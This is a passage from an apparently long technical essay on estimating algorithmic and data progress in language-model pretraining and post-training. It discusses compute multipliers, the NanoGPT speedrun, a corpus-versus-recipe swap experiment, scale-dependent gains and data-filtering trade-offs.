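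Much of that gap may instead arise because the formula used in the experiments includes E, the loss that no model can remove, while Ho and colleagues' preferred version leaves it out. If 1.7 of a total loss of 1.9 can't be removed, an exponent of 0.37 on the other 0.2 looks like an exponent of about 0.04 on the whole loss. Leaving out E shrinks β and β_year in nearly the same proportion, so β_year/β, which gives the rate of progress, hardly changes. Ho and colleagues also found that including E made little difference to their halving time. The ninefold figure is therefore weak evidence, and Whitfill presents it only as a first pass.

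The underlying problem remains, and nobody knows which way the bias goes. Whitfill suggests experiments that deliberately vary compute or algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* ran a similar small experiment and found a lower yearly rate.

### The estimates in order

The table converts each estimate into the factor by which the required training compute falls in a year. Ranges are 95% intervals unless marked otherwise.

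| Year | Source | What it covers | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet on ImageNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| 2022 | Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on ImageNet; requirement halves every nine months | 2.5 (1.4–8) |
| 2024 | Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts, 2012–2023; pretraining only | 2.7 (1.8–6.4) |
| 2025 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 38 benchmarks; some post-training gains, known distilled models removed | 6 (1–50 across model families) |
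| 2025 | MIRI | Index of ten benchmarks, 2023–2025; some post-training gains, distilled models included | 16 (median) to 60 (weighted average) |
| 2026 | Anson Ho, for Epoch AI | Personal judgement, counting all training compute | 10 (80% range 2–50) |

The higher estimates further down the table don't show that progress has accelerated, because the later studies measure different abilities and include more post-training. The intervals may also be too narrow. Ho's 2026 article gives an interval of 1.5 to 64 for the 2024 study after an update to its data. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures ability by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, and Ho's article puts its estimate at 3, with a range of 2 to 40.

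Ho's figure of 10 is a judgement based on all these studies, though Ho doubts parts of the evidence. At that rate, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a million-fold saving, although the two models' algorithms are not very different. Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent algorithms both help explain the fast measured rates.

Newer work gives more reason to expect different rates for different abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the near-best score at each level of pretraining compute, then checked whether curves fitted to older models still held for newer ones. The curves held on four of six benchmarks, which suggests that better software did little to improve the best models' scores on those benchmarks at a given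 amount of pretraining compute. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the older curves. That pattern is hard to reconcile with a single rate of 10 a year for all abilities.

The newest estimate, from October 2026, is mainly about the compute needed to run a model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four earlier estimates into a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Its main input, *The Price of Progress* (2025), tracked the cost of reaching fixed benchmark scores with open models and found a factor of about 3 a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of that gain to distillation into small models. A forecaster shouldn't use the pooled estimate as a rate for training, because a small model can take little compute to run even if the model it was distilled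 from took a great deal to train.

### How to report the rate

A forecaster should report a range, because small differences in the yearly factor compound quickly. Over three years, Ho's central figure of 10 gives a multiplier of 1,000, while the ends of the 80% range give 8 and 125,000.

The forecaster should also name the ability and the period, and state whether the estimate includes distilled and post-trained models. If it does, the forecaster should say whether the compute figures include post-training and the training of any stronger model used as a source. A forecaster might write, "From 2012 to 2023, the pretraining compute needed to reach a given loss on standard test texts fell by a factor of 1.8 to 6.4 a year. The estimate excludes post-training and combines better data with better algorithms."

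## Splitting the gain by swapping corpora and recipes

Released models show only how much data and algorithms have improved together. To separate the two, researchers have to train models for the purpose and control what differs between them. Most experiments of this kind vary only the data or only the training recipe. Entrants in DataComp-LM, a public contest, all use the same recipe and compete on data, while those in the NanoGPT speedrun, another public contest, compete on the recipe using the same data. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment that varied both.

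### Same recipe, different data

Entrants in DataComp-LM's filtering track start from a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. Each entrant selects a training set, trains a model on it with a fixed recipe at one of five compute budgets, and compares benchmark scores. The organisers found that even the smallest models, with about 400 million parameters, give some indication of which training sets do better for larger models.

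The organisers also built their own training set, DCLM-Baseline, and claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that most older web corpora in the same comparison are within a factor of three of one another in efficiency at budgets of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. A developer choosing among the older corpora could therefore make only a moderate gain, and much of the tenfold improvement came with the newer filter.

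Later corpora have produced further gains. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites NVIDIA runs that each trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. The average score on ten tasks was 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu, 57.0 with DCLM's corpus and 60.1 with the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, NVIDIA's own corpus. The last result is probably due in part to the rewritten text in Nemotron-CC. In earlier Physics of Language Models experiments, a model that had seen a fact 100 times in identical words often couldn't answer a question about it, but could when the training text worded the fact in different ways.

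The 7-point spread between these corpora is larger than the gain from the new architecture that *Physics of Language Models* tests. The project therefore trained all 64 of its models on one corpus. A team comparing two architectures on different corpora could easily credit an architecture with a gain that came from the data.

Tests like these don't measure the recipe's contribution, or whether a new corpus would help an old recipe as much as a modern one. To convert a gap in points into a compute multiplier, a researcher also needs to know how quickly the score rises with compute, which requires runs at several budgets.

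### Same data, different recipe

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants race to train a small language model on FineWeb to a loss of 3.28 on held-out text, using eight H100 GPUs. They can't switch to a better corpus, though they can change details such as the length of the training sequences. The first entry, in May 2024, trained a model with 124 million parameters using a GPT-2-style recipe and took 45 minutes. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a record of 81.2 seconds from May 2026. In June, Yiping Wang (2026) reported a record of 77.34 seconds, about 35 times faster than the first entry.

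Contestants sped up an already old recipe 35-fold in about two years, mostly by importing or adapting techniques that other people had developed, many before 2024. Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, therefore spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives about 1.6× a year. Over two years, the rate would be more than 5× a year. Gundlach also estimates that nearly all of the speedup came from performing fewer operations, with faster software and better use of the chips adding only about 1.1× in total, so the gain in time is close to a compute multiplier.

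The speedrun has one model size and one target, and contestants tune their entries for that target. Its founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work in larger models. Changes to the architecture contributed most. A stricter version of the contest, which allows changes only to the optimizer, the schedules, the starting values and some hyperparameters, suggests that there is little gain without architectural changes. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents made about 10,000 runs over two weeks and cut training steps by 2%, from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930.

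The speedrun can't measure data progress, but reproductions of GPT-2 give a rough estimate. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 model's score on HellaSwag with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, while the original probably used about 100 billion. For the smallest GPT-2, the saving was about tenfold. Gundlach suspects that better text accounts for only 2× to 4× of this, because OpenAI had repeated its corpus many times and had not yet learned how to balance model size against training tokens. Fixing either problem counts as an algorithmic gain under the test for classifying improvements, since a team could have done it with OpenAI's data.

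### Patel and Han's experiment

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with old and new recipes on old and new corpora. Beren Millidge had suggested this swap experiment a year earlier. Its results are the most direct evidence so far on how much of the gain comes from data and how much from recipes.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose a published recipe to represent public knowledge of training methods and a public corpus to represent the available data. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, and differ in optimizer, activation functions, normalisation, initial weights and how the model represents word order. The corpora run from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipe and corpus at compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP.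 GPT-3's training used about 30,000 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets.

They scored the models with OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a multiplier of 12.0, or 1.51× a year over six years, and better recipes gave 3.7, or 1.24× a year. The two together gave 1.57× a year.

At this scale, the 12.0 gain from the newer corpora probably comes almost entirely from their quality and coverage rather than their size. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText, the oldest corpus, has about 9 billion tokens, so even it was large enough to train on without repeating data.

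Benchmark scores are noisy in models this small, which makes the multipliers noisy too. If ten times more compute raises the average score by 5 points, an error of 1 point changes the estimated multiplier by a factor of 10^(1/5), or about 1.6. To reduce this noise, Patel and Han repeated training runs with several seeds, or sets of random choices. *DataDecide* (2025) uses OLMES to check whether small runs can pick the better of two datasets for a billion-parameter model, and it averages three seeds at that size for the same reason.

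Patel and Han also tuned learning rates, which determine how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step. Without tuning, an old recipe can look bad only because its published settings suited a different model size. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of SGD, a simple optimizer. Researchers long considered it much worse than Adam for this kind of model, until other work found that it performs nearly as well with the right settings. But better hyperparameters are part of what newer recipes contributed, so an old recipe with a freshly tuned learning rate already includes some of the progress that the experiment is meant to measure.

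Patel and Han extrapolated, rather than measured, some of the values for the 2022 recipe (GPT-NeoX) and for The Pile. The Pile is also the exception to the upward trend, because models trained on it scored below models trained on the older OpenWebText. Starting the comparison from The Pile in 2020 would therefore give a gain of more than 12× in five years, or at least 1.64× a year instead of 1.51×. The choice of first corpus matters this much because the comparison has only one corpus for each year.

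### Dividing the combined gain

The calculations below use Patel and Han's figures but don't appear in their article.

The combined rate of 1.57× a year compounds to about 15× over six years. If data and recipes had helped independently, the combined multiplier would be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44×. So if both multipliers start from the 2019 model, a developer who already has one improvement gains less from the other.

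The contribution of each then depends on which comes first. If the new corpus comes first, it gives 12.0, and the new recipe adds only 15/12.0, or 1.25. If the recipe comes first, it gives 3.7 and the corpus adds 15/3.7, or about 4.1. The Shapley method averages over both orders. It uses logarithms because multipliers compound, so the contribution of data is

½ × [ln 12.0 + (ln 15 − ln 3.7)] ≈ 1.94,

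out of a total of ln 15 ≈ 2.71.

| Order | Data multiplier | Recipe multiplier | Data's share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus first | 12.0 | 1.25 | 92% |
| Recipe first | 4.1 | 3.7 | 52% |
| Shapley average | 7.0 | 2.15 | 72% |

Data therefore gets 72% and recipes get 28%. Spread over six years, the averaged multipliers are about 1.38× a year for data and 1.14× a year for recipes. Unlike the original pair, they multiply to the combined rate, so a forecaster who needs both rates in the same formula should use these.

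Patel and Han summarise their result as 3.24 times more efficiency gains from data than from recipes. They divide the 12.0x gain from data by the 3.7x gain from recipes, but dividing one multiplier by another exaggerates the difference. On a logarithmic scale, the gain from data is 1.9 times as large. After the Shapley averaging, data contributes about 2.5 times as much as recipes.

The interpretation of these multipliers depends on their baselines, and Patel and Han don't state which corpus they held fixed when they measured the 3.7. They may have started from the 2019 model and upgraded one side at a time, as the calculation assumes. Or they may have started from the 2025 model and put one side back, in which case 12.0 is the loss from returning to OpenWebText and 3.7 is the loss from returning to GPT-2's recipe. The Shapley split is 72% to 28% either way, because the same four multipliers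 appear in the two orders. But in the second case, the new corpus alone would give 4.1 and the new recipe alone 1.25, and each would be worth more, rather than less, once the other was in place.

Gundlach and colleagues found a clear example of this second pattern within recipes. When they removed modern components from a small model one at a time, the product of the individual losses was 3.55×, but removing all of them at once made a difference of only 1.33×. For the whole path from LSTMs, the kind of network most language models used before 2017, the product was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. The product can therefore be too large either because improvements replace one another or because they depend on one another, and a forecaster needs to know the baseline to tell which.

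A mixed baseline would be a more serious problem. If Patel and Han had measured data with the old recipe and recipes on the new corpus, the two multipliers would describe consecutive steps from the 2019 model to the 2025 one, and their product would have to equal the combined gain. But the product is 44 and the combined gain is 15, so at least one of the published figures would have to cover something different from the others, such as another compute budget. If 44 were the right total, data's share would be 66%, so the broad conclusion would still hold.

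### Additive scores and overlapping savings

Patel and Han describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent, since one effect for the corpus plus one for the recipe explained 88% of the variance in OLMES scores. This and the finding that the gains overlap by a factor of three can both be true, because the overlap is measured in compute and Patel and Han's result is in OLMES points.

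Suppose the old recipe on the old corpus needs four times as much compute to gain its first 2 points, but only a further doubling to gain 2 more. Small models often behave this way on multiple-choice questions, where they score close to chance until they reach a certain size. If a new corpus and a new recipe each add 2 points alone, each has a compute multiplier of 4, and multiplying these predicts a combined multiplier of 16. If the two together add 4 points, the gains are additive, but the old recipe on the old corpus could gain those 4 points with only 4 × 2 = 8 times the compute. When gains are additive, multiplying the separate multipliers gives the correct combined multiplier only if the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.

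An explained variance of 88% is also compatible with a large interaction. If the new corpus alone adds 10 points, the new recipe alone adds 4, and both together add 12, then the recipe adds only 2 points on the new corpus, half of what it adds on the old one. An additive model still explains 99% of the variance in the four scores, because most of the variation comes from the corpus. Researchers measuring overlap should report the four corner scores, with margins of error, at the same budget as the multipliers. Patel and Han's grid of scores is for 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a third of the budget used for the 12.0 and the 3.7.

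### Loss or benchmarks

Most research on recipes uses loss, which is much less noisy than benchmark scores. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as a measure of how well a pretrained model compresses the information in text, and notes that it doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning. Loss works well when every model trains on the same corpus, as in the speedrun, but it can't be used to compare corpora if each model is evaluated on text from its own corpus.

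One reader who commented on Patel and Han's article objected that they should have used perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) anyway. They could have done so by scoring every model on the same held-out text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI does this internally, and that it compared 13 of its base models by their loss on a fixed sample of its own code. But when comparing corpora, the choice of text can determine which corpus looks better. FineWeb-Edu's filter, for example, looks like progress when models are scored on Wikipedia and like decline when they are scored on ordinary web pages. A sample of code would favour whichever corpus contained the most code.

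Benchmarks have a similar weakness. Many OLMES questions test school knowledge, and filters like FineWeb-Edu's favour text that contains it. Some of the 12.0 may therefore reflect how closely the 2024 and 2025 corpora fit this kind of test, and the Pile's low score probably reflects a poorer fit. Gundlach raised this worry about HellaSwag before Patel and Han published, and finds the claim that most progress is data progress more convincing for specialised benchmarks, where developers can collect data for the skill being tested.

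Despite the objection, loss isn't the better choice for this experiment. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that developers pay for better data to improve benchmarks and practical applications, and that perplexity probably misses the gain. If so, measuring everything by loss on general text would capture the full gain from recipes but very little of the gain from data. A better design would use several unrelated groups of benchmarks and report a multiplier for each. Loss could still measure the gain from recipes, with the corpus fixed, and Patel and Han compared the GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX recipes by loss on FineWeb-Edu as a check.

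### Which recipes count

The recipe multiplier of 3.7 is low compared with the speedrun. At the speedrun's rate of 1.6× a year, six years of better recipes would give about 17×, more than the 12.0 that Patel and Han found for data. The comparison isn't fair, because speedrun contestants tune for a single loss target at a single model size, while OLMo-2's developers wrote their recipe for models with billions of parameters and had no reason to optimize it for a few hundred million. Still, it means that data accounts for most of the gain with the recipes developers published for large models, but may not with the best recipe anyone could have used at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

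Other small-scale evidence is closer to Patel and Han's figure. In a later post, Gundlach reports that the ablation experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply a gain of 2.85× from 2019 to 2023, or 1.3× a year. In the same post, Gundlach infers a gain of 6.77× over those years from the speedrun.

OLMo-2 also leaves out several recent improvements. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists techniques from DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, and OLMo-2 lacks most of them. One missing technique is the mixture-of-experts architecture, which uses only a fraction of the model's parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues put its value at up to 2×. If the full 2× carried over to models this small, the recipe multiplier would rise from 3.7 to 7.4. The data comparison is also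 incomplete, because Ultra-FineWeb is a filtered corpus and Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which the leading companies use widely.

Patel and Han's main reservation about their result is that recipe research probably did something more valuable than save compute. Much of it made larger training runs possible. As models and clusters grow, parameter updates can explode or vanish, memory runs out, and training becomes impractically slow. Changes to normalisation and starting values keep large runs stable. FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the model's main calculations, eases the limits on memory and speed with little or no reduction in the number of operations.

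A multiplier measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP barely reflects such work, because the old recipe trains without trouble at that size. At 10²⁵ FLOP the old recipe might fail completely, in which case no amount of extra compute would let it match the new one and the multiplier would have no finite value. Forecasters therefore can't treat the 28% share for recipes as the share of progress that would have been lost without recipe research, because without that research developers might not have been able to use most of the compute they have added since 2019.

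## Checking whether the split holds at larger scale

The swap experiment went up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* puts the largest pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 million times more. Data's 72% share holds at that scale only if the gains from data and from recipes keep the same relative size as compute grows. No larger swap experiment seems to be public, but researchers have studied recipes and corpora separately at several scales.

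### Why a multiplier can grow without a new invention

Suppose an old recipe gains 2 points on a test for every tenfold increase in compute, a new recipe gains 3, and both score 10 points at 10¹⁸ FLOP. On a graph of score against the logarithm of compute, the recipes are two straight lines that spread apart from that point. At 10²⁰ FLOP the new recipe scores 16. The old one needs 10²¹ FLOP to match it, so the multiplier is 10. At 10²² FLOP the new recipe scores 22. The old one needs 10²⁴ FLOP to match that, so the multiplier is 100. If the lines were parallel, the multiplier would be the same at every scale.

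For any two such lines, the multiplier is proportional to

C^(s_new/s_old − 1),

where C is the compute used with the new recipe and s_new and s_old are the slopes. In the example the exponent is 3/2 − 1, or 0.5. A developer who quadruples compute every year would therefore see the multiplier double every year, although neither recipe has changed. A forecaster who plotted the multiplier against time might think that researchers were making discoveries at a steady rate.

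### Which algorithmic gains grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect in the changes to language-model training between 2012 and 2023. They revised their paper in 2026, changing several of its main figures, but commentators still quote the November 2025 version.

The researchers started with a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the architecture that replaced LSTMs after 2017 and underlies nearly all current language models. They replaced individual components with older ones and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

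| Component | Older version | Newer version | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement of normalisation | After each block | Before each block | 1.87 |
| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Encoding of word order | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Type of normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Several common ones | Cosine | Under 1.05 |

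Moving from LSTMs to the modern Transformer cut the compute needed by only 7.9×. Multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7×, which is too high because the gains overlap.

The figure of 7.9 applies at a loss of 5.3, which a Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP. At a loss of 4.4, the Transformer's advantage was 29×. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and subtracted the part of the loss that no model can remove. The remaining loss fell with training compute C, in proportion to C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for Transformers. Because these exponents differ, the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute.

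A Transformer with most of its components returned to their 2017 versions had an exponent of 0.089. Gundlach and colleagues consider this close enough to 0.093 to treat the later components as scale-invariant. But if the small difference is real, those components' combined multiplier would double between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the Chinchilla rule instead of measuring it. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any extra compute on larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022, the Chinchilla results showed that the two should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla loss formula was correct and used it to predict the loss of a model built by the Kaplan rule. They then calculated how much compute a model built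 by the Chinchilla rule would need to reach the same loss.

At 10²⁰ FLOP the two rules nearly agree, and the multiplier is only about 1.2. At 10²⁴ FLOP the Kaplan rule gives a model with 1.2 trillion parameters and just 140 billion training tokens, and the multiplier is about 18. It isn't clear how many developers followed the Kaplan rule, so some of this gain may not have occurred in practice.

### From small models to 2023

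Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers gives 352×, the Chinchilla rule gives 3.7× and everything else gives about 2.6×, for a total gain of 3,360×. The first two changes, both scale-dependent, account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

The LSTM experiments stopped near 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the total depends on extending a fitted line across five orders of magnitude. Anson Ho, who considers the study the most direct evidence for scale-dependence, calls this extrapolation heroic in the Epoch AI newsletter. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in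 all their tests, so that conclusion is much safer than the figure of 3,360.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the November 2025 figures to estimate how much of the gain came from growth in compute. Between 2017 and 2025, the multiplier rose by 21,400× along the historical path of compute, but by 155× with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the 155× came from replacing LSTMs.

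### What the missing factor of 6.5 says about data

The total of 3,360× is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues' fit to published models implies for the same period. In the study's November 2025 version, the total was 6,930×, which was about 3.2 times smaller. The study leaves data out, so better data might explain the gap, but these figures don't establish that.

The study by Gundlach and colleagues doesn't show that better data explains the gap, because they trained every model on text from C4 and didn't test other datasets. They list data selection as one possible explanation, along with better tokenizers, errors in the fitted exponents and many small innovations that they didn't test. The gap may not be real, because the 22,000 figure lies within the range from their sensitivity test.

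The gap also doesn't set an upper limit on data's contribution, because both totals measure progress by loss on general text. Data could have contributed far more than 6.5× to benchmark scores without changing either total.

### How the reference model changes the rate

Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in size, with compute growing at its historical rate of about 4.1× a year. The multiplier grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2× against a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, so the growth rate is zero. Both rates are correct, but only the second shows a forecaster that researchers have stopped finding improvements.

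The result of exactly zero depends on assuming that mixture-of-experts is worth 2× at every scale. Forethought cites two studies with higher estimates, 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain grows with compute. The multiplier would then rise with scale even when measured against a dense Transformer, again without a new invention.

Critics of the study point to techniques it didn't test, including fine-grained mixture-of-experts, which divides a model into hundreds of small experts, and newer optimizers such as Muon, which by one estimate is worth about 2×. Gundlach and colleagues stopped at 2023 because the estimate they were trying to explain stopped there, so the omission matters little for that period. But their results can't show whether algorithmic progress has slowed since then.

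The reference model also matters for the swap experiment. Its oldest recipe, GPT-2's, already used a Transformer, and every combination of recipe and corpus used the best balance of parameters and tokens the researchers found. The recipe multiplier therefore leaves out both large scale-dependent gains, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule. LSTMs were already obsolete by 2019, but the Chinchilla rule came later, so a comparison of 2019 with 2025 should include it.

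In a rough calculation, accounting for the Chinchilla rule could lower data's share of the logarithmic gain from 72% to 48%. The rule is worth a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute, which raises the averaged recipe multiplier from 2.15 to about 8, while the data multiplier stays at 7.0. The calculation assumes that developers would otherwise have followed the Kaplan rule, and that the other multipliers are the same at 10²² FLOP as at 10¹⁹.

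### Why larger models may need less filtering

The data multiplier can change with scale too. A small model can store little, so learning to predict junk leaves less room for anything useful. A larger model may have room for both. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* tested this by adding web pages with their words in random order to a sample of raw Common Crawl. A model with 15 million parameters did worse with any amount of scrambled text, but a model with 330 million parameters, trained for long enough, did better with most of the mixtures than with the raw sample alone. One likely reason is that a scrambled sentence about Paris still has "France" and "Paris" close together.

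Strict filters also leave too little text for large runs. The best 10% of Nemotron-CC is about 630 billion tokens, so a developer training on 15 trillion tokens would have to use it about 24 times. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) studied the trade-off between quality and repetition in models trained on images and captions. With enough compute for six passes over one pool of data, a developer can use the best pool six times or the three best pools twice each. The best pool loses value with each repetition, so the right choice depends on the amount of compute.

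*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found the same pattern in language models, even without repetition. The researchers, most of them at Apple, ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, using questions from outside the test sets. They trained more than 500 models with up to about 10²² FLOP and fitted curves to the results. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the best choice was to keep only the top 3% of the text. At 10²³ FLOP, the fitted curves favoured keeping 30%. The best percentage followed

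F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25.

Extrapolated, the formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is less compute than the largest current runs use. That is far outside the range of the data, and the researchers warn that another formula might fit better at that scale. The shift was also much more gradual when they held model size fixed and increased only the number of tokens.

The same work tested a fixed filter in two larger runs. The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on either unfiltered text or the 10% that the filter ranked highest. On ten benchmarks, the models trained on filtered text led by 62.3 to 56.0 after 140 billion tokens, and by 66.5 to 63.3 after 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The lead in points halved, but the compute multiplier may have fallen less, because each extra point takes more compute at higher scores.

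### When no filter beats a filter

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compares raw Common Crawl with five filtered versions to find which text gives the best model when compute is not a constraint. The strictest filter keeps about 2% of the tokens. In samples of 670 million tokens, the raw text gave the worst model at low compute but the best at high compute.

Larger collections need much more training before raw text outperforms filtered text. For a model with 1 billion parameters, raw text overtook text filtered with the RefinedWeb method after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes for 2 billion tokens and ten for 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Extending these trends to 240 trillion tokens gives a crossover near 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest runs. This evidence suggests that filtering raw web text will remain useful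 until training reaches that scale.

The crossover at 10³⁰ FLOP is compatible with the 4 × 10²⁵ from the Apple formula because the two start from different text. The higher figure is for raw Common Crawl, which is full of menus, spam and broken pages, while the lower one is for Nemotron-CC, which had already been cleaned and deduplicated. Muennighoff and colleagues also found in 2023 that filtering mainly helps noisy datasets. A forecaster can therefore expect strict selection among decent pages to lose its value long before basic cleaning does.

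### How repetition changes the best mixture

Besides keeping or deleting pages, developers can show a model the best ones more often. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted web text by quality and trained models with 850 million parameters on two mixtures. In the first, 80% of the training tokens came from the best 5% of the text, so the model saw that text about 16 times. In the second, 48% of the tokens came from that text, and the model saw it about 10 times. The two models did equally well at first, but the one with more repetition finished with a higher loss.

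Liu and colleagues found that an ordinary scaling formula missed the effect of repeating data. They fitted it to models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, and it predicted lower losses for larger models than those models achieved. They then built a formula in which the model learns less from each further repetition. Its average error was 0.15% in tests that included a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 425 billion tokens. A developer who picks a strict filter from small trials, where no data repeats, could likewise overestimate how well larger models will perform.

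Repetition is still worthwhile when the text is good and the model is small. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), German models with 350 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, gave better answers when trained repeatedly on strictly filtered text than when trained on a random selection. Text from a weaker filter gave poor results despite similar repetition. Training took about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a scale at which the Apple formula also favours strict filtering. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the best number of repetitions for high-quality text rises slightly with model size, so larger models may gain somewhat more from a small, high-quality corpus than a fixed limit on repetition would suggest.

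### Data can also change the slope

The most extensive comparison suggests that the effect of scale varies between data improvements. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) made 23 versions of a web corpus by filtering, removing duplicates and rewriting. They then trained more than 2,000 models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. The changes to the corpus altered the exponents in the loss formula as well as the constants, so loss fell with scale at different rates for different versions.

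Stricter filtering didn't reliably make the slope steeper. As Ardalani and colleagues applied successive filters, an exponent rose, fell twice and then rose again. The ranking of the datasets changed with scale and with whether compute or text was the limit. Mixing rewritten and original text beat using either alone, but the best proportion changed as models grew. So the best corpus at 10¹⁹ FLOP may not be the best at 10²², and an improvement that looks useless in a small trial may help in a large one.

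The choice of reference corpus can matter even more than the slope. OpenWebText, the 2019 reference in the swap experiment, was large enough for every run there. But by the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10²² FLOP needs about 180 billion tokens, or 20 passes through OpenWebText, and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs more than 4,000 passes. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula caps the value of a repeated corpus at 16 times its size, so beyond some point a model trained on OpenWebText could not match one trained on a modern corpus, however much compute it used. The multiplier for data since 2019 would then be infinite, even if the newest filters brought no improvement over the corpora of 2024.

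The current corpus and recipe are better references than those of 2019 for forecasting the next few years. A swap experiment could use them at 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, with the filter tuned separately at each budget, and report how each multiplier changes with compute. A run at 10²¹ FLOP would take about 0.3% of GPT-3's training compute.

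## Estimating the role of data in post-training

Post-training is harder to study from outside than pretraining, because the leading companies publish neither their tasks nor the compute they use on them. Researchers have estimated the total gain from some post-training techniques, and in 2026 several teams varied the tasks or graders while keeping the training method fixed. Those teams used fairly small models, so forecasters still depend on indirect evidence about the leading companies.

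### Multipliers for post-training

Davidson and colleagues made the first broad set of estimates in 2023, covering five groups of techniques, one of which was better data for fine-tuning. Training a language model further on carefully cleaned scientific text had a compute multiplier of about 5 on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67 on mathematics, and used about 10% of the original training compute. Training a small model on a larger model's detailed explanations had a multiplier of about 10 and used 2.5% of the original training compute.

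Techniques that need no new training data also did well. Prompting a model to reason step by step improved its results on many benchmarks by more than a ninefold increase in training compute would have. Davidson and colleagues took all these figures from other people's papers, and many are lower bounds because the papers show only that an improved model beat some larger one. Each figure applies to one technique on certain tests, so a forecaster can't multiply them together or turn them into a yearly rate.

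Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) covers the largest change since then. It fits a curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute, then uses it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the estimate is about 9 times GPT-4o's actual compute. Other benchmarks and a pair of Claude models gave multipliers between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

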